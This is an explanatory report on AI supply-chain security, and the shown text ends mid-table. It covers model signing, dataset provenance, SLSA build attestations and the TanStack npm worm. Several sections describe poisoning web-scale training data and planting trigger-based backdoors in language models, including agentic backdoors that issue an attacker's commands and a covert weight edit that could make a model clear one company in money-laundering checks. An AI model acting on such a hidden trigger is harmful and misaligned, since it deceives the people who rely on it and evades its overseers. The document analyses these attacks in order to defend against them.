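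Signing prevents a malicious distributor from altering a model unnoticed only if users verify signatures and refuse unsigned models. Even then, a malicious hub could hand out an old version, so CoSAI overstates the protection when it describes the risk of a distributor altering a model as "completely eliminated".

CoSAI answers sceptics with what it calls the claimant model. A signature ties a claim, such as "this model has this hash", to an identity, and users decide which identities to believe. If a claim turns out to be false, everyone can see who made it and trust that signer less in future. This works well for companies such as NVIDIA and IBM, which have reputations to lose and would find it hard to deny releasing a model they had signed.

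Signing is much less useful when the user doesn't already know the signer. Google's (2023) plans for model signing gave the example of PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers uploaded a doctored model under a misspelling of its developer's name. Google argued that with signing, such a model would either fail verification or be traceable to the attacker. But the signature may lead only to a newly created email account that doesn't reveal who the attacker is.

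CoSAI also claims that signing makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when something goes wrong. This seems doubtful, because if a signed model turns out to be harmful, the signature is evidence that the developer released it in that state.

Revocation, or withdrawing trust from a signature after the fact, is a limited remedy for a malicious signature. A Sigstore certificate expires within minutes, so nobody needs to revoke it, but the signature it supported stays valid indefinitely. If a developer discovers that someone signed a malicious model from her account, she has to tell users, and they have to block that model themselves. Sigstore's documentation suggests that a small organisation might keep such a blocklist, and leaves the recovery of a stolen account to the login provider. The log also keeps the thief's entries permanently alongside her own, a problem that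 speakers discussed at KubeCon + CloudNativeCon Europe (2025), and she would presumably rather recover her identity than abandon it.

Signing is most convincing as a way to detect changes after release. *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025) pairs it with scanning. A scan applies only to the scanned copy, and a signature can show that the copy about to run is identical. Pearcy writes for HiddenLayer, which sells a scanner and helped develop OMS, but the point holds for any kind of inspection. A month of testing a model for backdoors would be worth little if the company couldn't tell whether it later deployed the same files.

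### Who signs, and who checks

Google's 2023 plan included building signing into the software that saves and loads models, and adding badges on model hubs to steer users towards signed models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced the first stable version of the OMS tool, which came out on 4 April 2025. The specification followed in June. Version 1.1.1, released that October, was still labelled "alpha", which normally means early test software.

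NVIDIA was the first large adopter. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, published in July 2025, reports that since March, before the signing tool's stable release, the company had signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue. NVIDIA signs them just before publication, so the signature doesn't protect against changes made between training and signing. IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore, and Pearcy reported in July 2025 that Google was trying out OMS on Kaggle, its model hub. These companies run their own hubs or have security teams. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, and in April 2025 Red Hat still listed integrating signing there among its hopes for the future.

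CoSAI's guide, which OASIS Open, the standards consortium that hosts the coalition, released publicly in November 2025, describes three levels of maturity:

- At the first, the developer signs the model's files and users can check who signed them and whether anyone has changed them.
- At the second, signatures form a chain. When the insurer fine-tunes a model and signs the result, its signature would refer to the signed base model, so that a customer or auditor could follow the links back.
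- At the third, developers also sign structured claims about how they trained a model and how it scored in tests, and companies use software to accept or reject models according to those claims.

As of 2025, OMS provides the first level. Its format has room for further information, such as details of the training data, but the documentation describes this as future work. The level a company can reach also depends on its suppliers. The insurer cannot build a chain back to a base model whose developer never signed it, and CoSAI expects companies to need a way to handle suppliers at different levels.

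Schorlemmer and colleagues provide the most detailed data on signing on Hugging Face, which covers the period before OMS. They checked the commits, or saved changes, of the 128,338 public models with at least five commits. In 2023, developers made about 2.02 million commits to these models and signed about 1,240 of them. Hugging Face marked only 296 of those signatures as valid, which is roughly one for every 6,800 commits.

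A valid commit signature on Hugging Face was of limited use. It covered only one set of changes, and the same model could have both signed and unsigned changes. Users also could not check signatures themselves, because Hugging Face collected developers' public keys but did not publish them. They saw only Hugging Face's verification result, which did not help if they wanted to check Hugging Face itself.

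These figures don't measure the use of OMS, but the comparison with other registries still helps to predict it. Maven Central has required signatures since 2005, and 97.1 per cent of its files in 2023 had them. Docker Hub, the main registry for container images, provided its own signing tool but made its use optional. All of its signatures were valid, but only 1 per cent of images had one. The SolarWinds attack and the government standards that followed had no discernible effect on signing rates at any registry. Developers who had signed once were far more likely to sign again, so the main difficulty seems to be getting them to sign the first time. Schorlemmer and colleagues caution that their method shows only correlation and assumes that developers on the different registries behave alike. Hobbyists who share fine-tuned models may well behave differently from Java developers. Still, the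 evidence suggests that signing will become common on Hugging Face if the hub requires it or makes it automatic, and that a good tool and news of attacks will not be enough.

A signature protects users only if someone checks it, and the number of signatures doesn't show how many people do. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the instructions for checking the models that its serving software uses, provides some indirect evidence. The software automatically compares checksums, hashes that catch damaged or altered downloads, but leaves the signature to the user. To verify it, the user has to install two tools, find the model's 64-character profile identifier, look up the matching version in a file inside the container, download the model, the signature and the certificate, and run the verification command. By default the container downloads its own copy of the model, so unless the user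 makes it use the copy she has verified, she will run files she hasn't checked.

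## Can training datasets be signed and traced?

The insurer's purchased file of questions and answers is as easy to sign as a model. A signature on the base model's training data would prove much less, because the developer probably used a vast number of web pages that strangers wrote and can still edit.

### Why web-scale data is hard to sign

LAION-5B, a dataset for training image models, consists of five billion captioned images, which would take up several hundred terabytes. Storing and serving that much data is expensive, and republishing other people's pictures raises copyright and privacy problems, so the maintainers publish a list of web addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) points out that people treat such a list as a fixed dataset, although the images behind it can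 change at any time. A signature on the list would still verify even if somebody had replaced every image. The maintainers did publish some hashes, but only of the text of each address and caption.

Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, publish full copies of their content, called snapshots. A curator can sign a snapshot, but must sign each new edition separately because the content keeps changing.

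Developers then mix such sources. English Wikipedia supplied over 75 per cent of the words that Google used to train BERT, an early language model, and 1.5 per cent of the Pile, a popular text collection. They also remove duplicates, filter out bad pages and crop images. The result has different bytes from its sources, so the sources' hashes and signatures no longer match it. The developer can sign the finished mixture, but users have to trust that she assembled it faithfully.

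### Buying expired domains

Carlini and colleagues describe two ways for an outsider to insert poisoned examples, which are altered to change what a model learns, into these datasets. The first, split-view poisoning, works on datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. When a website owner stops paying for a domain name, anybody can register it. An attacker searches the published list for images on expired domains, buys the cheapest domains that host many of them, and puts his own images at the old addresses. Anyone who later downloads the dataset gets the attacker's images with the original captions.

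"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker who spent $60 on expired domains at 2023 prices could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or of the similar COYO-700M. LAION-400M is an older and smaller relative of LAION-5B, and 0.01 per cent of it is about 40,000 images. According to the paper's text, $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02 and 0.79 per cent of each of the ten datasets studied, though its table gives slightly lower figures. Older datasets are easier targets because more of their domains have expired. But COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in the meantime.

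These small shares are enough to do damage. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The model put a chosen picture in the wrong category in 60 per cent of cases. In a second experiment, the attack made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as explicit more than 90 per cent of the time.

The researchers also bought six expired domains from each dataset, recorded who requested the missing images, and sent back only an error message. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker who owned those domains could have poisoned.

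"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" found no sign that anyone had bought expired domains to poison a dataset. For Conceptual Captions, the original images were still available for comparison, and the only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. The evidence for LAION-400M is weaker. Nobody had kept the original files, so the paper compared numerical summaries of the images and found that about 175 million had changed within months of release. A check of a few thousand of the domains involved found nothing malicious, but a careful attacker could have controlled some of the others.

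### Editing a page just before the archive copies it

The second attack, frontrunning poisoning, targets snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo bad edits to Wikipedia within minutes, but if a snapshot copies a page before then, the bad edit stays in that snapshot permanently.

The attacker therefore needs to know when Wikipedia will copy a given page. English Wikipedia makes a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. The process takes nearly a day, goes through the articles in a fixed order and runs at much the same speed each time. Wikipedia also publishes the time at which each snapshot starts. The attacker can estimate:

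*time of copying ≈ start of this snapshot + (time of copying last time − start of last snapshot)*

If the last Wikipedia snapshot reached an article nine hours after it began, an attacker expects the next one to do the same and makes his edit shortly before. Wikipedia doesn't publish when it copied each article, but he can work it out by checking which edits in the public record made it into the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimate that he could time an edit to within about an hour of the copying, and roughly 32 per cent of reversals take longer than that.

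"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles, allowing for edits made too late for a snapshot and edits that volunteers undo before it is taken. The researchers made no edits, and they expect that limits on editing and bans on offending accounts would keep a real attacker well below that figure. An attacker targeting only a few articles, however, could try each of them repeatedly. Of the 35 other languages they examined, 22 were easier to poison than English, and the highest estimate was 25.3 per cent.

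### The price of a hash for each item

Dataset maintainers can guard against expired domains by publishing a hash of each image. They compute the hash when they collect the image and list it next to the image's address, and the user's download tool discards any image that doesn't match.

Two of the older datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, already included hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them. After they contacted the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M, added image hashes. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the most widely used download tool. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no hashes.

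Hashes also reject harmless changes, because a website that resizes its pictures or saves them in another format changes their bytes. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the original hash. A user who insisted on matching hashes would lose 1.8 million available images, nearly all of them presumably harmless, and keep a third of the original dataset. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when a picture changes only slightly, would keep more images, but they offer little protection because an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match one.

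Per-item hashes don't protect against a timed edit, because Wikipedia's snapshot already contains the bad edit when anybody hashes it, and every later check will succeed. Carlini and colleagues propose two changes to the timing of snapshots. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when it will copy a given page. If volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism and the copying takes 24, this would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or 89.5 per cent, of articles from a random bad edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before release, which would catch about 90 per cent of bad edits rather than 50. Neither change helps much if the edit looks reasonable to a human reader.

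Both defences depend on the maintainers being honest. To guard against a dishonest or hacked maintainer, Carlini and colleagues suggest recording addresses, captions and hashes in a public log, much as Sigstore does with certificates. Someone could then notice if a maintainer gave one user a different list from everyone else's.

### How few documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, challenged researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must poison a certain percentage of the training data. That assumption was reassuring for large models, because even 0.1 per cent of an enormous dataset is more text than most attackers could place.

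They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). Each model got training text in proportion to its size, so the largest saw over 20 times as much as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish, to teach the model to write normally until it met the trigger and then produce nonsense. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and trained every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

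A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Souly and colleagues considered whether the extra clean text used to train larger models might dilute the poison, but larger models also need fewer examples to learn, and the two effects seem roughly to cancel out.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the stage at which the insurer's engineer works. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. In earlier work they cite, 100 poisoned examples, few enough for one annotator to write, taught a model to treat chosen phrases as negative.

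The result has important limits. Gibberish is harmless and easy to teach, and Anthropic's own summary restricts the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The study didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, so they didn't measure how many an outsider would have to post online to get 250 past a developer's filters.

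Even with these limits, the finding suggests that documenting most of a model's training data is unlikely to protect it. Suppose the largest model's training text consisted of 260 million documents of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each. A curator who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a one per cent chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. Verifying the origin of 99.9 per cent of the documents would still leave 260,000 unverified. Souly and colleagues repeat an estimate that an attacker who poisoned 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia would control about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a common training collection. That is over a thousand times the share that was enough to poison their largest model.

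### Later tests with other behaviours

Several papers from 2026 examine how far the result extends. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that poisoning has become more plausible, but argues that a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex behaviour such as stealing data.

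Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text of which 0.1 per cent, roughly half a million documents, was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived and was stronger in the larger models. When the trigger appeared, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 10 to 93 per cent of test prompts, depending on the type of trigger. Without the trigger, the poisoned models behaved normally and scored about as well as clean ones.

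With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the command appeared on 1.4 per cent of prompts. This figure is rough because it comes from a single run with the less effective type of trigger. Still, the attack used ten times as many documents as Souly's for a much weaker effect, which suggests that more complicated behaviours need more poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment can't show whether the number needed stays constant as training data grows.

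*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite trend with model size. The poison consisted of posts in public discussions that made models favour one named entity over another. After being trained to follow instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. The two findings may be compatible, because clean training has many chances to correct a general preference but few to correct a reaction to a trigger that never appears in clean data.

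The percentage of poisoned data still matters when attackers want to make a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how a model's perplexity on clean text, or how badly it predicts the next word, rose with the poisoned fraction ε. The relative increase was Δ ≈ Cε^a, where C is a constant and the exponent a changes with the model's size and the length of training. Adding clean data therefore dilutes this kind of damage.

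### Signing, logging and listing the data

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand issued voluntary joint guidance on these problems, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency's announcement, only encourages federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

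Under the guidance, organisations should sign the original version of a dataset, and whoever changes it should sign each revision. Organisations should also record changes in a signed log that allows additions but no alterations. An engineer who crops an image, for example, stores the cropped version as a new entry with a note of what she did. Before each training run, the organisation should check the database's certificate and, if the check fails, stop the run and audit the data. For web datasets, the guidance adopts most of the defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed, including a hash for each item.

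A dataset can also appear in an AIBOM. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* extends CycloneDX, a common format for bills of materials, with fields for AI systems. The fields for the model, the container and the system's outputs each hold a hash, but the training data field holds only a description of the source datasets and their access conditions. That description isn't enough to identify the data when a dataset is a list of web addresses. Two companies could truthfully enter "LAION-400M" but have trained on different images because they downloaded the images in different months.

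These practices would have had very different effects on the two attacks.

| Practice | Expired domains | Timed edits to Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash of each item, taken at collection | Catches replaced images, if the download tool checks | Misses the edit, because the hash covers the edited page |
| Signature on the published dataset | Misses replaced images if the dataset is a list of addresses | Misses the edit, because the curator signs a snapshot that includes it |
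| Log of sources and changes | Doesn't prevent the attack, but helps to find the images that came from the domain | Doesn't prevent the attack, but helps to find text that came from the page |
| Dataset entry in a bill of materials | Helps to find affected models, if the entry identifies the downloaded copy | Helps to find affected models, if the entry names the snapshot |
| Random copying order, or a delay before release | No effect | Stops most obvious vandalism, misses subtle edits |

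Signatures and logs are more useful after the developer receives the data, because they can expose an employee or intruder who alters the stored copy. Even a proof that the developer trained on exactly the signed data would not show that the data was clean when it arrived.

The guidance also recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" poisoned examples, provided there are only a few of them. Five months later, however, Souly and colleagues found that a hundredfold increase in clean fine-tuning data barely weakened a backdoor. Clean training after the poisoning may still help, as in their language-switching experiment, but mixing more clean data in with the poisoned examples seems to do little.

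The guidance offers no equivalent of a signature for pages crawled from the web, since there is no trusted original to hash. It suggests accepting an item only if it appears on many independent sites, and it advises organisations that can't vet crawled data to avoid it for now. It describes removing malicious material from the training data of large models as "a best-effort endeavor". Hu and colleagues want developers to treat the origin of training text as part of a model's security, but because nobody can guarantee clean data, they consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before it runs them.

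## What does build provenance prove, and how did malware come to carry it?

A build service turns source code into a package in one automated run and can sign a record of that run, whereas nobody can sign a record of how every page on the web was written. The insurer's engineer can check the build record before she installs her inference engine. In May 2026, however, attackers published 84 malicious package versions whose signed records were genuine and accurate.

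### What the signed record contains

Build provenance is usually written as an in-toto statement. The statement's subject lists one or more artefacts, each with its hash. A type field holds a web address that identifies the kind of claim, such as one about a build, a code review or a security scan. The rest of the statement is the claim itself. In-toto leaves the content of the claim open, and SLSA specifies what a claim about a build must contain.

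SLSA provenance for the insurer's inference engine would hold these fields:

- The builder, which is the service that ran the build and vouches for the record.
- The build type, which tells the reader how to interpret the other fields.
- The parameters. External ones are choices that the engine's developers made, such as which repository to build from, and internal ones are the service's own settings.
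- The inputs, or "resolved dependencies", which are the files that the build fetched.

The reference to the repository is an external parameter, and the source code is listed among the inputs rather than in a separate field.

If the signature is valid and the hash, builder and repository match what the engineer expects, she knows that that builder produced this package in a build of that repository.

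She knows less about what happened during the build. SLSA allows the build's own steps, which the engine's developers write, to supply the hashes of the finished files. If malicious code gets into the build and changes the package, the service will sign a record containing the malicious package's correct hash. The list of inputs can also be incomplete, since SLSA requires only a "best effort" even at its highest level.

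The engine's rating also does not cover the packages the engine depends on. SLSA's maintainers deliberately excluded dependencies, because otherwise no project could earn a level until all its suppliers had. A draft addition, the SLSA Dependency Track, would grade how carefully an organisation records and checks the third-party packages it brings into its builds.

### What each level adds

SLSA's Build Track has three levels above zero, which means no provenance at all.

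| Build level | What the build service has to do | What this protects against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Produce provenance automatically, with or without a signature | Honest mistakes, such as building the wrong revision of the code |
| 2 | Run the build on hosted machines, and generate and sign the provenance itself | Changes to the package after the build |
| 3 | Also stop builds from influencing one another, and keep signing keys away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build |

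The gap between Levels 2 and 3 matters most here. At Level 2, the service must have some control to stop its customers from tampering with the provenance, but the specification sets no minimum strength for it. According to SLSA's summary of the level, an attack "may be easy to perform", but Level 2 should deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired.

Level 3 requires isolation even between builds of the same project. Open-source projects use one service both to test code from strangers and to release finished packages, so without isolation a stranger's code could interfere with a release. One Level 3 rule deals with caches, where a service stores files for later builds to reuse. One build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses.

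Level 3 still protects only "a well-intentioned build". If a producer sets up a risky build, the service will run it safely and describe it accurately. An early draft of SLSA had a fourth level that also required builds to be reproducible and to use a fixed set of inputs, with nothing fetched from outside. The maintainers dropped it from version 1.0 and may bring parts of it back.

An engineer can't tell a build service's level from its signature, because a signature from a Level 2 service is just as valid as one from a Level 3 service. The level describes how well the service protects its builds, so somebody has to assess the service before the engineer can trust its signatures up to that level.

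The Build Track also takes the source code as given. If an attacker persuades a project to accept malicious code, the service will build it and sign accurate provenance. Version 1.2 of the specification therefore added a Source Track, which covers how each revision of the code was made. Its attestations can record who was involved, whether reviewers approved the change and whether protections on the main copy of the code were on. Level 2 focuses on a reliable history and provenance for each revision, and Level 3 on technical controls that the project enforces continuously. The repository's owner decides the process, so users learn only that contributors followed the project's rules, even if those rules are lax.

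### How the attacker got into TanStack's releases

TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications, releases its packages through GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated tasks, called workflows, in response to events in a project. The release workflow used trusted publishing instead of a stored password for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. In trusted publishing, GitHub gives the running workflow a short-lived token that proves its identity, and npm accepts packages from whoever presents that token. The same identity lets the workflow sign provenance through Sigstore. Removing the stored password is good practice because attackers often steal such passwords, but the project's releases still depend on what runs inside the workflow.

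TanStack published its account of the attack the same day, 11 May 2026, and traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces it. The attack had three stages.

**Untrusted code ran with the project's rights.** Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, and GitHub can require a maintainer's approval before running a newcomer's code. TanStack had a workflow that measured how much a proposed change would enlarge its packages. Its trigger skipped this approval and ran the workflow in the project's own environment, so when the attacker proposed a change, the workflow built his code there. The person who wrote the workflow had foreseen some of the danger and given this part read-only permissions, but on GitHub those permissions did not apply to the cache.

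**The code poisoned the shared cache.** Workflows keep downloaded packages in a cache so that they don't have to fetch them again. The attacker's code added its own files to the cache and saved it under the label that the release workflow would look for. Two minutes later the attacker replaced his proposal with an empty one and closed it, but the poisoned cache remained.

**The attacker's files stole the release workflow's identity token.** Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted somebody else's unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the poisoned cache, and the attacker's files ran alongside the genuine ones. They took the token from the machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran because the tests had failed. A second accepted fix set off the same sequence.

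Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, the attacker published 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 packages. He had not stolen an npm password, changed the release workflow or got any code accepted into the project. The provenance correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, as well as GitHub's own machines.

Installing one of these versions ran the malware immediately. According to OSV's advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the malware collected credentials for cloud services, GitHub and npm, along with keys used to log in to servers. It then searched for other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware, which made it a worm.

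An outside researcher reported the packages about half an hour after the first one appeared. TanStack had no alert of its own for unexpected releases. It could not delete most of the bad versions because npm does not let a maintainer delete a version that other packages depend on. TanStack marked these versions as unsafe and waited for npm's staff to remove them.

### How far it spread

InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) gives the same count of 84 TanStack versions as the advisory and the postmortem. The counts for the whole worm are less certain. In *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, NewMaxx (2026) relayed figures from the security companies Aikido and Snyk of at least 169 packages and 373 malicious versions on npm and PyPI as of 12 May, but cautioned that the figures depended on who was counting and were still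 changing. The SLSA project later wrote of more than 170 packages.

The totals also depend on when the campaign, which its operators called Mini Shai-Hulud, is taken to have begun. Socket, another security company, traces it back to 29 April, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. It had already hit packages related to SAP, the business software company. Package counts are also a poor measure of the number of victims. When TanStack wrote its postmortem, it did not yet know how many people had installed the malicious versions.

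Several of the other packages belong to AI supply chains. NewMaxx's list includes `guardrails-ai`, a tool for checking language model output, and Mistral AI's packages on npm and PyPI. Mistral develops language models, but these packages are code that other programs use to call its service. An infected copy endangered the computers it was installed on but could not change the models' weights.

The malware also reached two OpenAI employees' computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days after the attack, reports that the attackers accessed some internal code repositories the two employees could use and stole "limited credential material" from those repositories. The company found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data or production systems, or altered its software. This is OpenAI's own account from early in the investigation,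 although it had hired an outside forensic firm.

The affected repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its applications. A thief could have used them to try to pass off a fake ChatGPT app as genuine. OpenAI replaced the certificates, arranged for platform providers to block new approvals under the old ones, and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. It found no unexpected approvals among those already given under the old certificates.

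OpenAI had been introducing new controls since an attack on another JavaScript library, axios, in March. They included software that checks the provenance of new packages and a rule that blocks package versions younger than a set age. The two computers had not yet received these controls. OpenAI states that the controls would have prevented the download. If so, the age rule would probably have blocked it, because TanStack's malicious versions would have passed a provenance check.

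Grafana Labs was another victim, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*. The security firm Mandiant, which examined the company's logs from 1 June, found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users.

### Was the malware really "Level 3"?

The SLSA project said that the packages' attestations were cryptographically valid but that the service behind them did not meet Build Level 3, the highest level in the specification. It was responding to several press reports that had described the attestations as valid at Level 3. npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2. The attack broke three of the isolation rules for Level 3, because one build poisoned another's cache, a build could access the signing identity, and the attacker's code persisted from one build to the next.

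The reply is right about the definition. The specification explicitly prohibits cache poisoning, so the project did not invent that rule to excuse the attack. The reports treated a valid signature as proof that a build met a particular level, which a signature cannot prove. TanStack's postmortem also supports the claim that Level 3 would have stopped this attack. According to the postmortem, the attack needed all three weaknesses. A build service that kept its caches separate would have removed one of them.

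Level 2 worked as specified. It stops an outsider from publishing an impostor package with provenance from a repository they do not control, but TanStack's attacker was working from inside the build.

Being right about the definition is little help to people who installed the packages, though. The project's reply concedes that a user who had insisted on the expected builder, repository and workflow would have accepted all 84 versions, because the provenance truthfully named all three. According to the project, "no amount of policy on the resulting attestation" makes up for an attacker's code running inside a trusted workflow. The dangerous trigger that let the attacker in is also outside SLSA's scope. *Don't become the next Trivy*, the Eclipse Foundation's guide to securing releases, likewise warns that if the release workflow is badly secured, the attestation "just faithfully records a compromised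 build".

Source attestations would not have helped either, because the malicious code never became part of TanStack's source and the two changes that started the releases were genuine fixes.

Level 3 also leaves builds open to other attacks. If the attacker had taken over a package that TanStack's release workflow normally downloads, an isolated build would still have run it, and the build service would have signed accurate Level 3 provenance for the result. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by handing the build to a shared workflow that somebody else maintains, so users depend on whoever controls that workflow, rather than on each developer, to set up a safe build.

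The reply recommends some checks that would have caught the attack. Both release runs failed, yet packages appeared on npm while they were running. According to the SLSA project, an alert for that combination would have gone off within minutes, although standard tools for verifying SLSA provenance do not check whether a run succeeded. Such an alert depends on luck, however, because the runs failed when the malware broke the tests, and a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer, according to TanStack's postmortem.

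Independent rebuilding is a sturdier check, though model training can't use it. A rebuilder's machines would not have shared the poisoned cache, so if the build was reproducible, the rebuilt package would have differed from the malicious one. This works only if the rebuilder is independent, since the same attack can compromise two services that run the same flawed software.

### Closing the route through the cache

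The attack on TanStack exploited known kinds of weakness. The security researcher Adnan Khan described cache poisoning on GitHub Actions in 2024, and GitHub had warned for years about the trigger that TanStack used. After the attack, TanStack removed the trigger, switched off its caches and pinned the outside components in its workflows to exact versions, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*.

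GitHub then changed the defaults for everyone. On 18 June, GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard tool for fetching code that refuses the most common unsafe uses of the trigger. Eight days later, it restricted access to caches, as GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes. Until then, every workflow could write to the cache it used, even if a stranger had triggered it. Now a workflow that an outsider can trigger gets read-only access to the cache of the project's main branch. If it tries to save something there, GitHub logs a warning and the workflow continues without saving.

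This blocks the route the attacker took at TanStack, even for projects whose maintainers have never heard of cache poisoning. It falls short of Level 3 isolation because workflows that start when a maintainer accepts a change, or on a schedule, can still write to a cache that the release workflow reads. An attacker who gets code into one of those workflows another way, such as through a hijacked dependency, could still try to poison that cache.

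Other changes address later steps. Since May, npm has offered staged publishing, in which a new version waits until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. This addresses a complaint in TanStack's postmortem that, under trusted publishing, any code in the workflow could obtain a token and publish without review. A maintainer asked to approve 84 unexpected releases would presumably have noticed that something was wrong. But staged publishing is optional, and it gives up some of the automation that made trusted publishing attractive.

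GitHub also announced that version 12 of npm would block packages' install scripts unless the user approves them, and would by default block dependencies from a web address instead of the registry. The TanStack malware relied on both features. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating a project's dependencies, now waits until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. The malicious TanStack versions were public knowledge within an hour, so even a one-day wait would have been enough, though waiting only helps if someone else finds the malware first.

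### When the provenance was missing

Provenance is more useful against an attacker who can't obtain it. In December 2024, attackers published malicious releases of Ultralytics, whose YOLO models recognise objects in images, both with and without attestations. On 4 December, they used a poisoned build cache, much as at TanStack, to insert a cryptocurrency miner into two releases, which Ultralytics' own workflow published to PyPI with valid attestations. Three days later, they used an old PyPI access token that nobody had revoked to upload two more malicious releases, which had no attestations.

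The valid attestations didn't warn users that the first two releases were malicious, but they helped investigators by accurately tying the files to particular runs of the genuine workflow. The investigators could then look for tampering inside those runs instead of looking for a stolen password. The later two releases had no attestations, which pointed to the leftover token.

In March 2026, attackers used a stolen credential to upload two backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a package for connecting applications to language models, directly to PyPI. Anyone who compared PyPI with the project's public repository could see that the repository had no matching releases, but `pip`, the standard Python installer, doesn't make that comparison.

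The attack on axios a week later is the clearest case of missing provenance. An attacker took over the npm account of a maintainer of axios, a widely used JavaScript library for sending web requests, and published two malicious versions. Genuine releases in the library's current series came from its GitHub workflow and carried provenance, but the malicious release in that series had none. A company that refused any version with weaker provenance than the one before it would have rejected that release without knowing anything about the malware. npm did not apply such a rule by default, so it protected only users who had set it up themselves.

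## Can a third party verify how a model was trained?

Rebuilding TanStack's packages on another machine would have exposed the malware. Nobody can check a model this way, because two training runs that follow the same recipe end with different weights. The insurer's engineer still has good reasons to want a check, since the developer of her base model may claim to have trained it only on licensed text, and a regulator may ask what went into the fine-tuned assistant.

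The finished weights reveal little about how a model was trained. Grác and Ukrop, in *Unpacking AI's black box*, an article from Red Hat's research arm, propose comparing a fine-tuned model with its claimed parent. Fine-tuning should change the later layers of the network most, so large differences in the early layers suggest that the parent may be a different model. This comparison might catch a crude lie about a model's ancestry, but it would probably miss an edit made with ROME, a technique that changes a single fact in a model by altering relatively few weights. An attacker could use ROME to make a model clear one company in every money-laundering check, and Grác and Ukrop know of no way to detect such an edit.

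Better evidence has to come from the training run itself. An attested pipeline is a training system that records its inputs, settings and outputs as it runs and signs the record. Re-running means repeating some or all of the training and comparing the results. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing anything else about the computation.

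| Route | What the verifier has to trust | What a successful check proves | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attested pipeline | The platform's operator, or the maker of the hardware | The named program turned the named inputs into these weights | Less freedom for the engineer, or special hardware |
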